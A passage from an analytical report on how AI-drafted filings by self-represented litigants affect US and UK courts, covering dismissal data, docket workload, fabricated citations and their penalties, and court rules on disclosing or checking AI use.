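Judges may also react to how AI-drafted papers look. A judge who has just found a fabricated citation might read the rest of a complaint less generously, and length can annoy a judge too. Patrick Schiltz, a federal judge in Minnesota, wrote in dismissing one suit that a litigant cannot "dump hundreds of pages of documents on a court" and expect it to sift through them. James Tyminski, a defence lawyer in Ohio, told Law360 Pulse about a plaintiff who filed five or six very long amended complaints, which he thinks she drafted with AI. The court struck most of them and then threw out her case. Tyminski believes she would have recovered something with a lawyer, and his view carries some weight because his firm was on the other side. If he is right, AI helped defeat a sound claim and made the case less even.

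People who file AI-flagged complaints are more likely than other litigants to be newcomers, who might have done worse than experienced litigants with or without AI. The style measure also misses most people who rewrote a chatbot's draft in their own words, so the comparison is partly between careless AI users and a group that includes careful ones.

Location may also affect the dismissal figures, which do not adjust for it. The share of complaints that Cohen-Sasson flagged ranges from 15 percent in the Ninth Circuit, which covers the West Coast, to 33 percent in the Tenth, which covers several states around the Rocky Mountains, and judges in some regions may dismiss more cases for reasons unrelated to AI. Poverty seems less likely to explain the dismissal figures, since 27 percent of the AI-flagged plaintiffs had a fee waiver, compared with 24 percent of the others.

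Newer cases and different users could together produce much of a 7.5-point gap, so these figures are weak evidence that AI harms its users, but better evidence against a large benefit. In two of the eviction trials, the offer of a lawyer cut the rate of bad outcomes for tenants by 20 and 28 percentage points. If AI drafting helped federal plaintiffs by a similar amount, these figures would probably show some sign of it despite the biases.

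Some individuals do seem to benefit from AI help. Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google, sued four universities for racial discrimination after they rejected his son. He had approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations, and none took the case. Drafting with AI, he partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of the suits, according to Law360 Pulse. He is hardly a typical litigant, but his case shows that a lawyer's help is not always the relevant comparison, because some people cannot get a lawyer.

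Cohen-Sasson accepts that his data cannot distinguish between the explanations. He suggests studying judges' reasons for dismissal, having experts rate the merits of a sample of complaints, and running experiments with lay users. The ratings would be most informative if the experts saw only the alleged facts, not the wording of the complaints. If AI-flagged complaints alleged equally strong facts but still failed more often, the likely cause would be the drafting or the judges' reaction to it. If the facts were weaker, the cause would be the claims people chose to bring, or a chatbot's failure to draw out the facts that mattered.

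### More filings at the same success rate

Even if AI doesn't improve a person's chances once a case is under way, it can increase the number of people who obtain something. Among cases that ended within 180 days, Shah and Levy count about 390 settlements a quarter before AI and over 900 by the second quarter of 2025, an increase of roughly 500. Cohen-Sasson makes the same point about judgments, noting that a steady win rate across more cases produces more wins. But wins make up under 1 percent of the roughly 4,000 cases that end within 180 days each quarter, or a few dozen at most.

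The additional settlements are a gain for people who would otherwise have got nothing, but someone who would otherwise have hired a lawyer might have settled for more with one. Other people may get what they wanted without a recorded win. For example, an applicant who sues the immigration service over a delayed decision may drop the case once the decision arrives.

Along with the 500 additional settlements, there were about 1,300 additional dismissals a quarter, or about five for every two settlements. Many of the plaintiffs whose cases were dismissed had paid the filing fee and spent weeks on the case. The cost to defendants varies widely. A defendant may spend nothing if a judge dismisses the complaint before the defendant has to respond, or may first pay a lawyer to write a motion. The outcome data do not separate these two kinds of dismissal.

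These figures also provide little information about tenants and debt defendants in state courts. The most useful figures would be how many of them avoid a default judgment by filing an answer, and how many of those then defeat or reduce the claim.

### The work in each case

Shah and Levy measured activity inside cases by matching 46 million docket entries to cases in the 54 of 94 federal districts that publish complete feeds. Those districts handle about 80 percent of self-represented cases not brought by prisoners. The figures below are counts of entries in a case's first 180 days. "Common" and "rare" describe how often people represented themselves in that type of case before ChatGPT.

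| Entries per case | Before AI | Second quarter of 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All self-represented cases | 16.9 | 23.3 | +38% |
| Self-represented, in types where this was common | 16.4 | 24.3 | +48% |
| Self-represented, in types where this was rare | 19.0 | 19.2 | +1% |
| Cases with no self-represented party | 18.2 | 22.5 | +23% |

Self-represented cases used to generate slightly less early activity than other cases and now generate slightly more. The average court's total entries from self-represented cases rose to 2.58 times the earlier level, because there were 1.87 times as many cases and each had, on average, 1.38 times as many entries, up from 16.9. The growth in the number of cases therefore contributed more to the increase than the growth in activity per case.

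The large increases are recent. Averaged from late 2022 to mid-2025, the total was up only 64 percent. Nearly 90 percent of the increase by mid-2025 came from case types where self-representation was already common, such as civil rights and employment.

Docket entries measure work only roughly. A one-line scheduling notice counts the same as a 60-page motion, so 38 percent more entries could mean much more or much less than 38 percent more reading. Shah told Law360 Pulse that there seem to be more motions per case, and perhaps more pages. The mix of cases may also have changed. Challenges to immigration detention, which Shah and Levy list among the types of case where self-representation was common, have become more frequent, and they are urgent enough to produce many orders within weeks.

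Despite the additional activity, cases take about as long as before. Shah and Levy find that the share of self-represented cases closed within 180 days dipped during the pandemic and then returned to its earlier range. The results are similar at 90 days and one year, and for represented cases. However, the one-year figures exclude cases filed in 2025, when activity rose most.

The share of self-represented cases closed within 180 days has held steady, but the number closed in that time has roughly doubled, so judges and their staff must be working more, giving each case less time, or taking time from something else. The share could also be steady because weak cases that end quickly raise it while congestion lowers it.

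Tashea objects that people who talk of a burden overlook parties with lawyers, who are also filing more. A rough calculation supports him. Cases in which every party has a lawyer outnumber self-represented ones by about five to one, so a smaller rise in entries per case still adds a lot of work. Combining Zhang and colleagues' case numbers with Shah and Levy's entries per case suggests that represented cases account for about 60 percent of the growth in early docket entries since fiscal 2019, and about 70 percent since fiscal 2022. Self-represented cases still make up a larger share of that growth than of all cases.

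### Whether the two sides are reacting to each other

Shah and Levy raise an arms race as one possible future and warn that the increases so far are small compared with what years of it could produce. They are more careful about the present, finding that self-represented and represented cases became busier at the same time, as one would expect if everyone had adopted the same technology.

The 23 percent rise cannot be a response to the 38 percent rise, because the two figures come from different lawsuits. Cases with lawyers on both sides have no self-represented opponent to react to. The 23 percent rise in those cases could come from lawyers' own use of AI, from a race between lawyers, or from a change in the mix of cases.

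Represented cases are a doubtful baseline for self-represented ones. Using them assumes that whatever made them busier had the same effect everywhere, in which case self-represented cases would have gone from 16.9 to about 20.8 entries, leaving only 2.5 of the 6.4 additional entries to explain. But self-represented cases about patents, insurance and similar subjects hardly changed, even though the opposing lawyers in those cases can use AI too. Lawyers' adoption of AI is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. Something particular to fields such as civil rights and employment must also have contributed, whether that is heavier AI use by plaintiffs, a different set of claims, or more orders from judges trying to manage the cases.

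The count of entries in a self-represented case also combines the plaintiff's papers, the opponent's and the court's. Suppose a plaintiff files two additional motions, the opponent responds to both, and the judge rules on both. That makes six more entries, nearly the whole increase. The opponent has filed more in response, and has probably paid for it, but the exchange ends there. In an arms race, the opponent would add motions of its own and the plaintiff would answer with still more. The contest model predicts some reaction of this kind when the weaker side's costs fall, but we can't tell from the published totals whether it happened.

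Some opponents may be unable to keep up. Shah and Levy suggest that federal agencies could face a growing queue of lawsuits because filing has become easier for plaintiffs but responding has not become easier for the government. Of the areas they name, immigration looks more exposed than benefit appeals, because the number of people acting without a lawyer has risen in immigration lawsuits and fallen in social security appeals.

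To tell whether lawyers are filing more because their opponents use AI or because they use it themselves, researchers would need to know who filed each entry, when, and whether it was required or optional. They could then follow the same lawyers across many cases. Suppose a bank's lawyers used to file two optional motions per case. If they now file three against everyone, including opponents with lawyers and people whose complaints show no sign of AI, their own tools are the likely cause. If they file three only against people who use AI, and only after those people have filed something extra, they are probably reacting. Shah and Levy plan to study the timing of filings and identify the lawyers in each case. Their data on represented cases have a gap in the last quarter of 2024, just before the sharpest rise, which will make it harder to see which side increased its filings first.

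Even that comparison could mislead, because people who use AI may bring different claims. A stronger test would change only one side's costs. Researchers could run a randomized trial of an AI tool and count the opponents' optional motions in both groups, as the Massachusetts trials counted landlords' motions. They could use the dates when law firms adopted AI to study a change in the other side's costs. They would also need the opponents' legal bills, because a docket does not record how long a lawyer spent on a motion.

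## What judges, opponents and litigants report from individual cases

The people involved in a case can describe what a docket leaves out, including how much work a filing caused and whether the judge could follow it. Their accounts help explain how AI drafting helps or burdens people and how large the effect can be, but they don't show how common it is, because unusual cases attract attention and judges mention AI mainly when something has gone wrong. Someone whose AI-drafted papers were accurate may leave no sign of having used it. Strom (2026) points out in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* that no database tracks how often self-represented litigants succeed with AI. Failures are easier to study because Damien Charlotin's database of fabricated citations includes more than 2,000 court decisions.

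### Clearer papers and some good results

Some judges welcome AI drafting. Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, finds AI-drafted arguments easier to follow. The Law Gazette reports that in England, the lady chief justice and Sir Geoffrey Vos, as master of the rolls, have praised AI for helping self-represented people formulate their claims. Clearer filings save the court time and make the result more accurate if the judge would otherwise have missed a sound point.

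Opponents have less reason than tribunals to welcome statements drafted with AI. In one British dispute, described in the law firm didlaw's *Did the use of ChatGPT AI to draft a witness statement invalidate*, a claimant used ChatGPT to write a witness statement. The employment tribunal refused to reconsider the case, noting that the other side had had ample opportunity to test the evidence. The firm thinks tribunals may even be grateful for coherent statements, provided the facts in them are true.

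The best account of a good settlement comes from Fisher Phillips, a law firm that defends employers. *The ChatGPT Plaintiff* (2026) describes a self-represented plaintiff who filed a memorandum of more than 40 pages with hundreds of pages of evidence. The judge persuaded the plaintiff to settle, which spared the employer the cost of a reply. The amount was far from the norm for someone without a lawyer. The firm wants employers to take such plaintiffs seriously, so it has a reason to stress the amount, but it also knows what these cases usually settle for. The account does not show whether the employer paid because the claim was strong or because settling was cheaper than replying, as in a nuisance suit.

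AI has also helped people on the defending side. Rafal Goral, a British driver, had to queue to pay for parking and then received a £100 charge for breaking the car park's rules. He used ChatGPT to fight it, according to LADbible's *Man wins £100 parking fine battle after three years by using ChatGPT* (2026). *Free Legal Advice From ChatGPT Actually Helped A Man Win* (Ahmed, 2026) also reports that the parking company dropped the case. Hiring a lawyer over £100 would not have been worthwhile. The settlement model predicts this kind of result, because a company has little reason to pursue a small claim once the defendant can answer it cheaply. But the company took three years to give up, and Goral might have won without AI.

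### What opponents say the cases cost

Most accounts of opponents' costs come from lawyers who defend companies. They see the bills, but they also sell advice to businesses worried about suits from people without lawyers, and their clients would gain from tighter limits on those litigants.

Kristin White, a Fisher Phillips partner in Denver, told Strom that every litigator in her office has at least one case against a self-represented plaintiff. She suspects most of these plaintiffs use AI. She said defending such a case can cost 10 to 15 percent more than a typical employment claim because the plaintiffs demand larger settlements, file many motions and fight harder over discovery. That increase is fairly modest, and AI may not account for all of it. Typical employment plaintiffs probably have lawyers, so some of the extra cost may come from facing a layperson. Comparing these cases with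 self-represented employment cases from before ChatGPT would better isolate the effect of AI.

Minh Vu of Seyfarth Shaw, whose team defends businesses against disability claims, told Strom that her team has had at least four cases against plaintiffs using AI since mid-2025, and that they were far more expensive than usual. Some replies arrived within an hour of her filings. A plaintiff's lawyer normally chooses cases that can win and motions worth the effort, but these plaintiffs did not seem to worry about time or money. That fits the contest model, in which a party that can produce pages with very little time or money keeps adding them. Four cases are too few to show how most AI users behave.

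Colbert (2026), in *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs*, explains why a flawed filing can be expensive to answer. She worked at a defence firm in Minneapolis. In the summer of 2025, many of the complaints it received combined legal templates with AI-written passages. They looked professional enough to need a full response, but their arguments were often inconsistent or relied on law that did not apply. The firm had to answer every claim, because a party can lose an argument by failing to raise it, and someone had to check every citation. Colbert sympathises with people who cannot afford a lawyer and does not oppose their using AI, which makes her account more persuasive than a firm's marketing. She acknowledges that there are no comprehensive data.

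The best figure in dollars comes from a federal case in California, where the law firm Arnold & Porter asked for more than $210,000 for time spent on one self-represented plaintiff's fabricated citations and bad-faith filings. In December 2025 the judge awarded just over $66,000, so about $144,000 of the claimed cost will stay with the other side even if the plaintiff pays. Strom reports that the award was the largest penalty against a self-represented litigant in Charlotin's database at the time.

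That case shows how much one determined person can make an opponent spend, but the plaintiff is hardly typical. He wants the rights to single-character web addresses such as "a.com", and he said he was training five other people to bring AI-assisted suits. His appeal brief is 456 pages long and consists mostly of motions he had already filed, at least two of which the judge had criticised for fabricated citations.

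Other industries have similar complaints. Lawyers for mortgage servicers, the companies that collect home loan payments, describe a wave of suits with fabricated citations and long-discredited arguments (Spencer Lee, 2026, *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain*). One insurer has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT persuaded a woman to fire her lawyer and reopen a settled disability claim.

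Some law firms' advice could reduce these costs. In Law360's *First Steps For Companies Facing AI-Assisted Pro Se Suits*, lawyers at Stradley Ronon tell companies to assess every such suit early and consistently, so they can control costs and still respond fairly. A company that does this might settle a sound claim within weeks instead of fighting over poor drafting. It might also pay off weak claims for less than the cost of a motion, which would encourage more of them.

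### Fabricated citations and their penalties

Fabricated citations became widely known in 2023, when a federal judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers over a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Charlotin collects decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. He had identified 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve self-represented litigants, but more than 800 involve lawyers (Hicks 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). His worldwide count is most complete for the United States because court records there are easier to search. A UK tracker kept by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

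These numbers are small compared with the number of lawsuits. Charlotin logged 376 decisions in the third quarter of 2026. At the fiscal 2025 rate, people without lawyers file about 10,000 US federal civil cases a quarter, so even if all 376 had come from those cases, there would be fewer than four decisions for every 100 new suits. The true number of filings with fabricated citations must be higher, because some judges miss the citations or do not mention them. Still, Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many cases, "all things considered".

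The number also seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 decisions in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the first part of the fourth. At that pace, the fourth quarter would end at about 200, though he may find more decisions later. In April, OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reported that he saw the rate still rising, with ten cases from ten courts on one day. He credits the fall largely to better AI models. If AI use has kept growing, the share of AI-drafted papers with fabricated citations must be falling faster than the count, unless judges have become less likely to write about them.

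Other mistakes may be harder to eliminate. Hicks describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped good arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that a court had since set aside. As with a missing defence, a layperson is unlikely to spot these errors, whereas a represented opponent can pay their lawyer to look for them.

Courts usually respond mildly when a self-represented litigant cites a case that does not exist. Charlotin's database lists the following responses in 50 decisions dated from 31 March to 8 April 2026:

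| Court's response | Self-represented litigants | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| None recorded | 9 | 1 |
| Warning or admonishment | 16 | 4 |
| Order to explain | 2 | 5 |
| Filing struck or given no weight | 3 | 0 |
| Costs, disqualification or another sanction | 1 | 5 |
| Case or claim dismissed | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 35 | 15 |

About 70 percent of the self-represented litigants got no recorded penalty beyond a warning or admonishment. One of the four whose cases or claims ended also had to pay $1 in costs. By contrast, two lawyers in Alabama had to pay $55,597 and $35,603. An Oregon lawyer's bill for AI errors reached $109,700 in March, which may be a record for a federal court, according to OPB.

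Courts rarely impose monetary penalties on people without lawyers whose filings contain fabricated citations, but they are doing so more often. Strom counted at least 24 such penalties in the United States between the second half of 2023 and March 2026, more than half since December 2025. Charlotin told Strom that many of these people also file abusive suits, so the fabricated citations were often one of several reasons for the penalty.

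Dismissal can harm a litigant much more than a fine. In one of the four cases, an Oregon appeals court dismissed a woman's challenge to a decision by the state's utility regulator because she had cited fabricated cases. If her challenge was sound, drafting it with AI made her lose a case she should have won. The opponent benefits from such a dismissal, perhaps undeservedly. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher quoted by Willison (2025), is not surprised that people who cannot afford lawyers turn to cheap AI tools, and calls it a scandal that the tools have "betrayed" so many of them.

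### Long filings, tribunals and complaint bodies

Some judges worry more about the length of AI-assisted filings than about fabricated citations. In October 2026, Justice Susan Griffin of the British Columbia Court of Appeal ruled in the case of a self-represented man who told her he had prepared his submissions with AI. She warned that judges "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to people who rely on AI for irrelevant arguments (Mach, 2026, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*). Griffin described long lists of irrelevant citations, filings too wordy to understand, and an increasingly aggressive tone. She suspects AI is responsible for at least some of this, though her ruling identified no specific AI error in the case before her.

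Amy Salyzyn, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Mach that judges and tribunal members across Canada have described similar filings to her. Unlike defence lawyers, they have no client to please, but their accounts are still impressions of their workload, not measurements. Alex Mok, a Vancouver lawyer, also pointed out that British Columbia already had too few judges to hear applications on time. The same number of extra pages would do less harm in a court with time to spare.

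These complaints are compatible with the praise from other judges, because a chatbot can turn a confused account into a clear two-page statement or turn one grievance into four overlapping documents. The Law Gazette describes a British tribunal judge who received four documents totalling 47 repetitive pages that seemed to be AI-drafted. She asked for a single document in the person's own words. Her request suggests that a short document with some poor grammar would have served this person better than polished prose.

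British employment tribunals have some of the largest reported increases in claims. didlaw's *Is it a good idea to use AI to bring a case* cites minutes of a March 2026 meeting of the tribunals' presidents, which attribute a 39 percent annual rise to AI-generated submissions. AI is unlikely to be the only cause. Sian Harrison in the Law Gazette also points to new rights for workers and a lack of funding. Tribunals are now listing cases for 2030, so a worker with a sound claim may wait years for a hearing.

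A rise in requests for interim relief is easier to connect to AI. Interim relief is an order that can keep an employee's pay going until the full hearing, and it is available only in a few kinds of dismissal. Few people knew about it, and lawyers seldom asked for it because such requests rarely succeed. didlaw reports a hundredfold increase, to about 20 requests a month, which implies that there was previously about one every five months. Most of the requests come from people without legal advice, and chatbots are a likely reason so many of them now know about the procedure. Tribunals must deal with these requests quickly, so each weak one delays someone else's hearing.

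Some of these claims come from specialised software rather than general chatbots. Grapple Law, a British platform, drafts employment claims and legal letters for people without a solicitor. In *I'm Not Represented — I Just Used an App*, a guide for employers' solicitors, the barrister McIlveen (2026) tells them to treat Grapple's users as self-represented, since Grapple is not a law firm. The guide's existence suggests that these solicitors now expect to meet such claims regularly.

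AI also makes it easier to complain outside court. TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'* reports that UK councils and other public bodies are receiving more and longer complaints, with no extra budget to deal with them, and that many staff blame chatbots. Public bodies have to answer many complaints before anyone pays a court fee, so people have even less reason to hold back weak ones. But someone who gets a council to correct a mistake this way may never need to sue it.

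Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal judge in Minnesota, called the rise in AI-assisted filings "an existential threat to the federal courts", according to *AI-Powered Pro Se Litigation Is Flooding Federal Courts*, a guide for businesses by the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

If warnings and fines do not work, a court can restrict someone's filings. In November 2026, a Florida appeals court told its clerk to reject any further filings from one man unless a lawyer in good standing had signed them. He had filed more than 70 documents in a trial court since April 2025, many of them AI-generated, according to *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says* (Hill, 2026). The judges called abusive AI filing "a serious threat to the orderly administration of justice".

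This man was a disbarred lawyer with a fraud conviction, so he knew court procedure far better than most people who represent themselves. He averaged fewer than four filings a month, which many people could have managed without AI. An order like this spares the opponent and the court further work, and it affects only one person. But if that person cannot pay a lawyer, it blocks sound arguments as well as bad ones. If courts imposed such orders after a few long or clumsy filings, they would shut out some people with good claims.

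### How represented parties use AI

Lawyers use AI heavily too. Hicks cites a 2026 industry report in which most legal professionals said they used general-purpose AI tools at work. In a Law360 Pulse survey that summer, 96 percent of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI on the job, up from 80 percent a year earlier. These surveys measure how common AI use is, but not whether clients pay less or lawyers file more.

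Lawyers also make some of the same mistakes. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, June 2026) described a judge who removed the lawyers on both sides over their use of AI. Stanford HAI notes that district attorneys and even judges have produced fabricated citations. Opponents who complain about checking AI-drafted papers may be creating similar work for self-represented litigants, who are less able to do it.

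In debt cases, the side with a lawyer usually starts the dispute. *The Pervasive and Troubling Use of Coverage Attorneys in Assembly-Line Litigation* (Rosenbloom, 2026) describes how Massachusetts collection firms use non-lawyer staff to prepare suits in bulk, then hire substitute lawyers for most court hearings. The firms need little legal work per case as long as few people contest the suits. *Debt Collection Lawsuits Surge to Pre-Pandemic Highs* (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2025) reports that about half of debt suits in states with data have historically been for less than $2,000.

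Cheaper technology makes even smaller debts worth pursuing. David Engstrom told The New York Times that debt buyers can now analyse large batches of overdue accounts and profit from smaller balances (*It's Easier Than Ever for Debt Collectors to Take Consumers to Court*, 2026). For example, if a collector recovers on average half of what it sues for, cutting the cost of a suit from $300 to $200 lowers the smallest debt worth suing over from $600 to $400.

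How much of this is due to AI remains uncertain. The National Center for State Courts suggested in 2025 that AI might explain part of the rise in debt suits, because contract filings had grown much faster than other civil cases despite similar economic conditions. Contract filings rose by 21 percent in 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT's release, and by 15 percent in 2023. Older software and recovery from the pandemic better explain the 2022 rise. Tashea, in Georgetown Law's response, says that other studies provide evidence that corporate filers use AI, but the National Center's report offers only a hypothesis.

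The largest filers have grown fastest. According to Pew Charitable Trusts, the ten biggest plaintiffs brought 28 percent of Indiana's debt suits in 2019 and 47 percent in 2024. In Connecticut the top ten's share rose from 64 to 80 percent, though in North Dakota it barely changed. In 2025 one debt buyer, LVNV Funding, filed 23 percent of debt suits in the four states with data. The main cause seems more likely to be large companies that buy debts in bulk and already have systems to process them, whether or not those systems now include AI, than cheap chatbots, which should have helped small collectors as well.

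Like debt collectors, landlords who file many evictions can reuse the same complaint and often win without a contest. AI therefore saves them less drafting in each case than it saves a tenant who has never written an answer.

### Whether AI reaches the people being sued

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 percent of people sued over debts in Los Angeles respond. That figure comes from 2023 research and may have risen since, but even if AI doubled it, 88 percent of defendants would still not respond. In Santa Clara, 72 percent of complaints by self-represented plaintiffs showed signs of AI in 2026. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that AI reaches people who sue much more often than people who are sued over debts. Plaintiffs have already decided to act when they start drafting,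 while defendants may not recognise the debt buyer's name on the papers and, in some states, must pay hundreds of dollars in filing fees to answer.

Worledge and colleagues also audited 188 Los Angeles suits by debt buyers in which the court had granted default judgment because the defendant didn't respond. In 4 percent, a major defect should have prevented the judgment, such as the collector suing too late or lacking essential evidence. Another 10 percent had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount. In 32 percent, the collector should have corrected its papers before the court granted judgment. The court's research attorneys have an average of four minutes to check more than a dozen requirements in each case.

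The 4 percent represents only about eight cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 8 percent. The court reviews up to 30,000 requests for default judgment in debt cases a year, so a 4 percent error rate could mean about 1,200 judgments that it should have refused. Most of the audited judgments had no defect that would have changed the result. But the audit tested only the collector's paperwork, so it could not detect that someone had already paid, or that the debt belonged to another person with the same name, unless the papers showed it. A court usually learns such facts only if the defendant responds.

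More responses would also raise the collector's costs. Suppose each contested suit costs a collector $500 in lawyers' time. The average cost per suit is $30 if 6 percent of defendants respond and $150 if 30 percent do, enough to make many small suits unprofitable. The collector might then check its evidence before filing and drop the weakest claims, or it might use AI to answer defendants in bulk and keep suing at the same rate. So few defendants in Los Angeles have responded so far that collectors haven't had to choose.

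## Court rules on filings drafted with AI

A debt defendant who answers a lawsuit has to sign the answer. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a court paper certifies that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it, and that its factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will. The signer must first make an inquiry that is "reasonable under the circumstances". A case that a chatbot made up is not existing law, so citing it can break the rule even if the signer believed it was real. Rule 11 applies to self-represented litigants as well as lawyers. State courts have similar rules, and Williams points out that New York's also covers both groups.

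### The signature and the generous reading

The signing duty can conflict with the judge's duty to read self-represented papers generously. Suppose a tenant correctly argues in an answer that a landlord must repair a dangerous ceiling, but cites a fabricated case. A judge who reads generously would ignore the citation and apply the law, while one who enforces the signing duty strictly could strike the answer, and a tenant with a good defence would lose by default. Under Rule 11, judges can penalise the tenant for the citation and still rule on the defence, and they can expect less research from a tenant than from a law firm.

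AI drafting makes both duties harder to apply. A judge who reads a filing generously has to work out what the person meant, but a chatbot may have added claims the person never intended and cannot explain. A polished filing may also lead a judge to expect a lawyer's care from someone who cannot provide it. Williams cites judges who find that AI has improved the organisation of self-represented filings without improving the arguments.

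*When courts meet GenAI* (Butler, 2026) reports that Alaska's court system tends to be generous. It first tried to write a traffic-light guide for the public to safe and risky uses of AI, but the same use could be safe in one case and risky in another. It now trains clerks, librarians and self-help staff to talk to people who bring in AI drafts. Staff assume that a flawed document is an honest attempt, and the system's director, Stacey Marz, prefers correcting mistakes to punishing them. A clerk who explains that chatbots invent cases may save the opponent and the judge some work, but only if the person asks for help before filing.

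### The rules courts have added

Since 2023, many US judges and courts have issued rules specifically about AI. They differ mainly in what they require:

| Requirement | Example | In force from | Covers self-represented litigants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the use of AI | Northern District of Texas, Local Rule 7.2(f) | 3 September 2024 | Yes |
| Certify a check for fabricated material | New York State courts, model rule | 1 June 2026 | Yes, where a judge adopts it |
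| Do not use AI | Judge Michael Newman, Southern District of Ohio | 14 July 2023 | Yes, explicitly |
| Follow existing duties | New York State courts, general policy | 1 June 2026 | Yes |

Under the Northern District of Texas' *Special Order No. 2-98* (2024), a party who prepares a brief with generative AI "must disclose this fact on the first page", and the judge can make the party identify the parts that AI helped to write. A party who files a brief without the disclosure "certifies that no part of the brief was prepared using generative artificial intelligence". A party who uses AI without knowing the rule can therefore certify something false by saying nothing. Bloomberg Government's *Dallas Attorney Sanctioned For Not Disclosing Generative AI Use* (2025) describes a judge penalising a lawyer under this rule and Rule 11, though not for fake citations.

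The Texas rule covers only briefs, which are written legal arguments. A federal judge held that a self-represented man suing a credit union could not have broken the rule by using AI to write his complaint, according to Law360's *Texas AI Disclosure Rule Applies To Briefs, Not Complaints, Judge Says* (2024). For the same reason, the rule should not cover an answer, which is the filing that matters most to a tenant or debt defendant.

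The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026), signed on 25 March, created Part 161 of the state's court rules. Its general policy permits AI and says that courts should not make people disclose it, because their existing duties "already apply to all submissions, regardless of whether AI tools were used". An appendix offers judges an optional model rule. Under that rule, anyone who drafts with AI, including a tenant using a chatbot, must "carefully review the paper and independently ensure" that it contains no fabricated cases or other material, and their signature certifies that they did. They would not have to disclose that they used AI.

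Part 161 encourages judges who want a rule to use the model rule, but does not clearly forbid them to write their own. It also does not apply in federal courts. Judge Broderick, who sits in federal court in New York, requires a certification from parties who draft with generative AI, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray, which tracks such rules.

Some certification rules are stricter. The Northern District of Texas' *Certificate Regarding Judge-Specific Requirements*, a form for cases before Judge Brantley Starr, requires any AI-drafted language to be checked "using print reporters or traditional legal databases, by a human being". That form is for lawyers, but Law360's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist* reports that Judge José Arteaga in Pennsylvania requires self-represented litigants as well as lawyers to mark the AI-generated parts, name the tool and certify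 every citation.

Few courts ban the use of AI in drafting filings. *State and Federal Court Orders Regarding AI Usage*, from Lawyers Mutual of Kentucky, quotes Newman's ban, which applies to any "attorney for a party, or a pro se party". Ballard Spahr (2024), a law firm's alert, also lists a ban across the Eastern District of Missouri. At the other extreme, Judge Iain Johnston in Illinois simply reminds people of their existing duties.

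In October 2026, Ropes & Gray's *Standing Orders, Local Rules, and Decisions on the Use of AI* listed 5 entries that prohibit AI, 190 that require disclosure, verification or both, and 479 that suggest caution. In June, it listed 5 that prohibit AI, 145 that require disclosure or verification, and 357 that suggest caution. Some of the growth may come from wider coverage, because the October version added separate sections for state appellate and supreme courts. The entries include decisions in individual cases, so the totals are not counts of courts with each kind of rule.

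UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026) notes that many orders also don't clearly distinguish generative AI from AI in general. New York's definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions or recommendations, which could include a spell checker. Texas's definition is narrower, but it might still cover an app that translates a tenant's argument from Spanish.

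### What the rules would cost a tenant

A tenant who knows about a disclosure rule can comply by adding one line to a filing. The disclosure saves the other side little work, though. The defence firm where Colbert worked had to check every citation anyway. In a place like Santa Clara County, where most complaints by self-represented plaintiffs show signs of AI, nearly everyone would have to disclose. People who don't check their citations are probably also the most likely to miss the disclosure rule. Disclosure could also hurt a careful tenant if the judge reads a brief less generously after learning that it was drafted with AI.

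How much work certification takes depends on its wording. A tenant can look up many US decisions on free websites. If a motion cites eight cases and each takes ten minutes to find and read, the check takes 80 minutes, which is reasonable for a document that a chatbot wrote in seconds. If Judge Starr's wording applied to the tenant, the same check could require a trip to a law library or a paid subscription. The opponent would still check the citations, but would spend less time looking for cases that do not exist and telling the judge about them.

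A checking duty could also discourage padding. In the page-count model, a tenant and a landlord who each pay $5 a page file 1,000 pages between them, and each has an even chance of winning. If checking adds $5 a page for both, they file 500 pages and the odds stay even. But if the tenant checks more slowly, and checking adds $10 a page for the tenant and $5 for the landlord, they file 400 pages and the tenant's chance of winning falls to 40 percent. The same duty can therefore reduce the court's reading and favour the side with better research tools.

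Under New York's model rule, users should also understand their tool's "capabilities and limitations". Williams argues that nobody has the evidence to do this properly, because researchers have not measured how often each tool fails at each legal task, how serious the failures are, or how often users catch them. Under the state court system's policy for its own judges and staff, general-purpose AI is unsuitable for legal research and writing because it may invent citations, but it is often all a tenant has.

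A ban takes away the help altogether. Honest tenants would obey it, and courts would struggle to catch the others because AI detectors' results vary so much with their settings. Guo's *AI Court Rules Tracker* points out that some rules also treat products such as Lexis and Westlaw differently from other AI, which could disadvantage people who cannot afford them. In the page-count model, a tenant who pays $40 a page against a landlord who pays $10 has a 20 percent chance of winning. If a ban keeps the tenant at $40 while a permitted product cuts the landlord's cost to $5, the tenant's chance falls to 11 percent. The court would have far less to read than if both sides used AI freely, but the tenant would be at a greater disadvantage than before AI.

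Relying on existing duties adds no burden for a tenant. The R Street Institute, a think tank, argues that special rules are redundant because lawyers must already verify their citations, and that keeping track of many different orders could cancel out AI's benefits. This argument is strong for lawyers but weaker for laypeople. Many of them have never heard of Rule 11 and would learn something from a plain warning that chatbots can invent cases, provided it reached them before they filed.

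### Whether the rules work

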